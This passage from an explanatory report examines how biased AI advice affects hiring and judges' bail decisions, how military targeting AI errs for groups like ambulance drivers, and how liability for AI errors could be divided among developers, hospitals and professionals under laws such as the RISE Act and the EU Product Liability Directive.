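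Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet the generic AI still reversed the gender bias, because a slight influence on every decision can change the totals even when no single choice looks suspicious.

The pressure to put performance first was realistic, although adding up sums is a poor substitute for a job and a firm's lawyers might object to discrimination more than the participants did. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The fair models were about 85 percent accurate, compared with 91 or 92 percent for the generic ones. If an organisation tells staff to be fair but pays them only for performance, they have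 a reason to prefer the biased tool.

### Judges and risk scores

Experiments with real judges found smaller effects. The Public Safety Assessment is a score that helps American judges decide whether to release someone after an arrest or require cash bail. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from 70 to 75.5 percent but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the score alone would generally have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

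An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. But the score seemed to make the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky. If that is right, the way the judge used the score widened a gap between the sexes, even though sex was not an input, and an audit of the score alone would have missed this.

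*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there were much harsher than the score. When they did not see it, 52.7 percent of all cases were ones where they set cash bail and the score would have recommended release. When they saw it, the figure was 46.1 percent, still about seven in ten of the cases where it recommended release. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, similarly concludes that AI advice has so far changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

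Imai and colleagues also question whether risk is the right thing to compare. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but not whether bail would help. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, and bail might make some more likely to reoffend. Two groups could have equal scores and equal bail rates while bail prevented crimes in one group and only did harm in the other. Medical risk scores have the same limit, since a patient can be at high risk and still not benefit from treatment.

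### Who gets mistaken for a fighter

A system that infers who is a fighter from patterns of behaviour will make most of its mistakes about civilians who behave like fighters. Suppose it wrongly marks 20 percent of ambulance drivers as fighters, because they also use radios, travel at night and hurry to places that have just been attacked, but only 1 percent of other civilians. If 50 of a town's 10,000 civilians drive ambulances, the overall error rate is 1.1 percent. A test that reported only this figure would hide the danger to the drivers.

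Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that military AI can reproduce discrimination by race, ethnicity, gender, disability or immigration status, and that its errors may be invisible to the operator and in later reports. Lavender's reviewers reportedly often checked only that a target was male. This check protects women whom the system has wrongly marked, but not civilian men.

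The rule should set a maximum error rate for every group, because the law protects each civilian. Equal error rates alone would be the wrong aim, since an army could achieve them by making more mistakes about everyone else. The rule could require the armed force to test the system before any strike, using data from the place where it will be used and reporting results separately for groups such as medical staff, displaced people and men of fighting age. Human Rights Watch points out that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system for another. If the system performs badly for one group, the rule could forbid its use on people who may belong to that group, or require a different kind of evidence. For someone who may be an ambulance driver, that might mean checking hospital staff lists instead of collecting more phone data.

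After a strike, the unit could record what the system inferred, who died and what investigators later learned about them. A higher headquarters could then compare errors across groups. This comparison depends on honest records. If an army counts every dead man of fighting age as a fighter, its review will find no civilians among them. Human Rights Watch also wants common practices for testing, auditing and review after strikes, but it would halt the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist.

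### Who can carry which duty

One person can rarely see bias, because a single wrong flag looks the same whether bias or chance caused it. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of ill patients in one group and 75 percent in another. An 80 percent chance of detecting this gap statistically would require confirmed results from about 100 ill patients in each group. If 5 percent of a group are ill, that means following up 2,000 of its members. A radiologist who sees a few missed bleeds a year could never find the gap by herself, but a hospital that combined its records might, and a developer with many hospital customers could do so sooner.

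A nurse can still act at the bedside on a bias that others have found. For example, the HHS letter suggests training staff to look for other signs of respiratory trouble when a pulse oximeter may be reading too high. The duties could be divided as follows.

| | Person who decides | Hospital or armed force | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Learn for which groups the tool is weak | Test it by group on local cases and set limits for each | Examine the training data; disclose inputs and results by group |
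| In each case | Make the extra check for those groups; give a reason for accepting or rejecting the advice | Provide the time and information for the check | Show a warning when a known weakness may apply |
| Afterwards | Report a suspected pattern | Compare errors and overrides across groups; suspend the tool if it exceeds a limit | Correct the model and warn other users |

The comparison afterwards has to cover the tool's advice and the final decision separately. In the two-group example, an audit might find that the tool flagged 45 of the second group's 50 ill patients but doctors acted on only 23 of those flags. Retraining the model would not help the other 22 patients. The hospital would need to change how doctors respond to a flag that is usually wrong, perhaps by ordering a cheap second test for everyone the tool flags.

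## How much liability should developers and institutions carry?

Dividing duties among a developer, a hospital and a radiologist achieves little if neglecting them carries no penalty. Liability rules determine who pays when a patient comes to harm, and therefore who has a financial reason to prevent it.

In a variation on the radiologist's case, her hospital cut the time for reading a head scan from four minutes to ninety seconds when it bought the software. The software misses a faint bleed, she agrees that the scan is clear, and the man goes home and dies. With four minutes, she would probably have found the bleed.

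### Who could have prevented the death most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the hospital reads 20,000 head scans a year, 400 of which show a bleed, and the software misses 40 of them. The radiologist finds half of those 40 if she spends ninety seconds on each scan and 80 percent if she spends four minutes, so the shorter time leads to 12 more missed bleeds a year. Her time costs €120 an hour. The supplier could halve the software's miss rate by spending €3 million on better training data.

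| Precaution | Cost | Missed bleeds prevented in a year | Cost of preventing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes for every scan | €100,000 | 12 | €8,300 |
| Four minutes only for the 2,000 patients on blood thinners, who have 100 of the bleeds | €10,000 | 3 | €3,300 |
| Better software, if one hospital uses it | €3 million | 10 | €300,000 |
| Better software, if 100 such hospitals use it | €3 million | 1,000 | €3,000 |

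With these figures, the hospital and a supplier with many customers can each prevent missed bleeds for about €3,000. If only one of them is liable, the other has little reason to take its own precaution. The radiologist controls neither the schedule nor the software, but she can read the scans carefully in the time she has and tell the hospital when she needs more.

### The professional pays if the developer disclosed enough

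The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give developers immunity from civil claims over AI errors when "learned professionals", such as doctors, use the product to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any that users can't see. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explains each omission in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes.

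The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure mode. Suppose a developer learned on 1 March that its software often misses faint bleeds, and told nobody until June. The family of a patient who died in May could sue, but would have to show that the delay caused the death.

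If the supplier in the missed-bleed case had made the required disclosures, the family could normally sue only the radiologist and the hospital. If a careful colleague would also have missed the bleed in ninety seconds, the claim against the radiologist would probably fail, leaving only a claim against the hospital for cutting the reading time. The family might also challenge the supplier's immunity. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who exercises "independent professional judgment" when using tools, and a lawyer could argue that ninety seconds was too short for the radiologist to exercise it.

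Like the learned intermediary rule, the bill rewards developers for warning professionals. But it gives developers less reason to fix the weaknesses they disclose, or to look for new ones harder than their competitors do. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, says professionals would keep their duty to verify the system's output. But knowing that the software misses one bleed in ten doesn't help a radiologist much if she has no time to look for the missed bleeds.

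The bill is not law. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still in committee, and the date it was due to take effect, 1 December 2025, has passed. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### The developer pays for defects

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantial update can count as a new product.

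A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. One example in the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, is a smoke alarm. Software that looks for bleeds has a similar purpose, so the missed bleed counts against it. But one miss does not prove a defect, because nobody can expect software to find every bleed. A court might accept a miss rate of 10 percent overall but not 40 percent for faint bleeds.

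Disclosure protects the supplier much less here than under the RISE Act. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable misuse can include mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. So a supplier would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a tired radiologist trusting a clear result.

The family has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must then presume:

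- **a defect**, if the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm;
- **a causal link**, if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect;
- **a defect, a causal link or both**, if proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the family shows that what it cannot prove is likely.

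The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The last one would probably matter most to the family, because a missed bleed is less obvious than an exploding bottle, the recitals' example of a malfunction. They would not have to explain how the model works. The recitals also treat missing logs as a breach of safety rules if the law required the product to keep them, so suppliers have a good reason to build logging in.

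The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes the family, although national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from the hospital. No contract can limit the family's rights under the directive. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops its own software, and may also count as one if it substantially modifies someone else's. Integrators who adjust the software for local use could therefore expose their hospital to a claim.

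A supplier can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, so it can't use its own lack of testing as a defence. Countries may remove this defence. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that nine countries were keeping it, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft law left it out.

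Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Covington reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

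### The directive that Europe dropped

The Product Liability Directive does not help the family prove that the hospital was careless to cut the reading time. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have made fault-based claims easier. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* says the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because governments seemed unlikely to agree, so fault-based claims still depend on national law.

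The European Parliament returned to the question in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act does not give an injured patient a claim for compensation.

### No one may blame the machine

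Under California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

The law changes little when AI only advises. If a radiologist has signed the report, nobody would claim that the software acted alone, though the supplier could still blame her and she could blame the schedule. The law matters more when software acts without approval, for instance by cancelling a patient's appointment.

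### The hospital, the whole group or a fund pays

*Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023) proposes enterprise liability for hospitals, which would make them broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. One reason is that the same AI can perform very differently in different places, and a hospital can test the software on its own patients and change its own schedules. The proposal depends on hospitals getting the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. Without it, a hospital would be liable for faults it could not find, much like the doctors whom Lawton and colleagues call liability sinks.

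A broader version would treat everyone behind a clinical AI system as a common enterprise. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) addresses the difficulty of dividing responsibility between doctors, healthcare organisations and others with different legal duties. If the members were jointly liable, the man's family could claim the full amount from any of them, and the members would have to settle their shares among themselves. Sundholm (2025) would combine common enterprise liability with more flexible FDA review, partly because approval under that review would not guarantee protection from lawsuits.

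A no-fault fund would pay without anyone having to prove negligence. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme already covers injuries from medical treatment this way, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. The new European directive lets countries use or create compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for cases where no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

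A fund's effect on safety depends on how it raises its money. Suppose one in ten of the 20 bleeds the hospital now misses each year leads to a death, and the fund pays €500,000 for each death. The cost is €1 million a year, or €50 a scan. If every hospital pays the same €50, none saves money by improving its own record. If the charge depends on each hospital's record, a hospital that halves its missed bleeds saves €25 a scan. Hospitals would then also have a reason to hide their mistakes, so the fund would need independent audits.

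### What the RAISE symposium recommended

The RAISE symposium met in Maine in October 2023 and published its conclusions in February 2024, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare*. An article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that participants saw AI as a tool supporting the clinician, which leaves the clinician in charge. They also said that technology companies "must accept some portion of the legal liability" when a system leads to harm "and it is at fault". The principle is reasonable but doesn't settle how large that portion is or who must prove fault.

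### Who pays for the missed bleed?

| Scheme | What the family must prove | Who pays | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Negligence by the radiologist or hospital | The radiologist or hospital, if the supplier qualifies for immunity | Suppliers disclose known weaknesses |
| European directive | A defect that caused the death, with help from presumptions | The supplier, which may recover part from the hospital | Suppliers test, improve and keep logs |
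| AB 316 | Whatever ordinary state law requires | Whoever is liable under that law | Little change for AI advice |
| Hospital enterprise liability | Negligence within the hospital system | The hospital | Hospitals set safe schedules and monitor the software |
| Common enterprise | That the group is liable for the death | Any member, for the full amount | Members check on one another |
| No-fault fund | That treatment caused the injury | The fund | Depends on how the fund sets its charges |
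| RAISE | Not specified | The clinician's side, with a portion from the company if the system was at fault | Depends on the size of the portion |

Several of these schemes could leave the family with nothing. If the software was as safe as anyone could expect, the radiologist did all she could in ninety seconds, and a court found the schedule reasonable, only the fund would pay the family.

Of the fault-based schemes, hospital liability fits this case best, because the hospital made the cut and could have reversed it for the patients at highest risk. This scheme would work better if the hospital could recover money from a supplier that had hidden a weakness or failed to fix it. Hospitals can arrange some of this themselves. Stanford HAI suggests that they use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability, and negotiate away disclaimers that shift it to users. A large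 hospital chain is more likely to get such terms than a rural clinic.

### Would developer liability slow useful tools?

A supplier pays for the harm its software causes but doesn't automatically profit from the harm it prevents. Suppose radiologists miss 60 bleeds a year without the software and 20 with it. If the supplier had to pay for all 20, it could lose money on a product that prevents 40 missed diagnoses a year. The supplier could raise its price, but hospitals might not pay more unless their own liability fell.

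This is a good argument against making suppliers pay for every error, but a weaker one against the European directive, which makes them pay only for defects. According to its recitals, clearer rules will even encourage companies to adopt AI. That is possible, since a hospital may be more willing to buy software if the supplier will pay for its defects, but there are no results yet to test the prediction.

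### Would user liability discourage doctors?

Protecting developers moves more of the risk to doctors, who may respond by avoiding the software. The American Medical Association has said that AI will improve care only if doctors trust it and have protection from liability, according to *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?*. Doctors who use the software already have a reason to agree with it, given how mock jurors treated radiologists who rejected a correct flag. If the developer is immune, a patient's family has fewer parties to sue, which increases the pressure on doctors to agree with the software.

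Making the hospital pay would reduce the pressure, as long as the hospital did not then punish the doctor. It could promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override with a recorded reason, even if the override turned out to be wrong. The promise would not cover a doctor who ignored the scan altogether.

### Would sharing liability weaken everyone's checks?

Suppose three parties would each pay a third of a €600,000 loss. A €250,000 precaution that would certainly prevent the loss is worth taking, but it would save each party only €200,000. None of them has a reason to take it alone, and each may hope that another will. Joint liability only partly changes this, because a party that might have to pay the full amount at first can expect to recover most of it from the others.

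Tying each party's share of liability to a specific task works better than splitting it equally. A contract could make the supplier pay if it concealed or failed to measure a high miss rate, and the hospital pay if it allowed less reading time than the supplier's tests had assumed. In the missed-bleed case, the hospital would then bear most of the cost if the supplier had tested the software with four-minute readings and said so.

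### Why little of this reaches military suppliers

The RISE Act would not apply to a commander's decision because the people he may harm, unlike a doctor's patients, are not his clients. The European directive has no general exemption for military products, but the family of someone killed abroad would first have to find a European court that would hear the case and apply European law.

State immunity is a larger obstacle. The US government can be sued only where it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims against it, but excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat in wartime. Courts elsewhere generally cannot hear claims against a state over what its armed forces did in a war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing lawsuits over Nazi war crimes. Even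 if the court in Tehran rules for the families from Minab, they may never collect from the United States.

Private suppliers do not share the state's immunity automatically, but American law gives them a contractor defence. The Supreme Court set out its terms in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

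1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence prevents families from suing a supplier to challenge a design that the government chose. It also gives suppliers a reason to disclose known dangers, as the RISE Act would. How the defence applies to AI is less clear. A government can specify the size of a hatch, but may not be able to specify precisely how a model trained on data will classify a school. A company that sells the military a general-purpose model might also struggle to show that the government had approved the model's design.

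Suppliers may have further protection when their products are used in combat. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat. The companies therefore never had to defend in court the displays that had made the airliner's altitude hard to follow.

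A military supplier's main financial reason to prevent such errors is therefore its contract with the government. An army could withhold payment if the software failed to show the age of its data, or require the supplier to contribute to a compensation fund for civilians. But the army would have to be willing to pay for those terms, and the civilians they would protect have no part in the negotiation.
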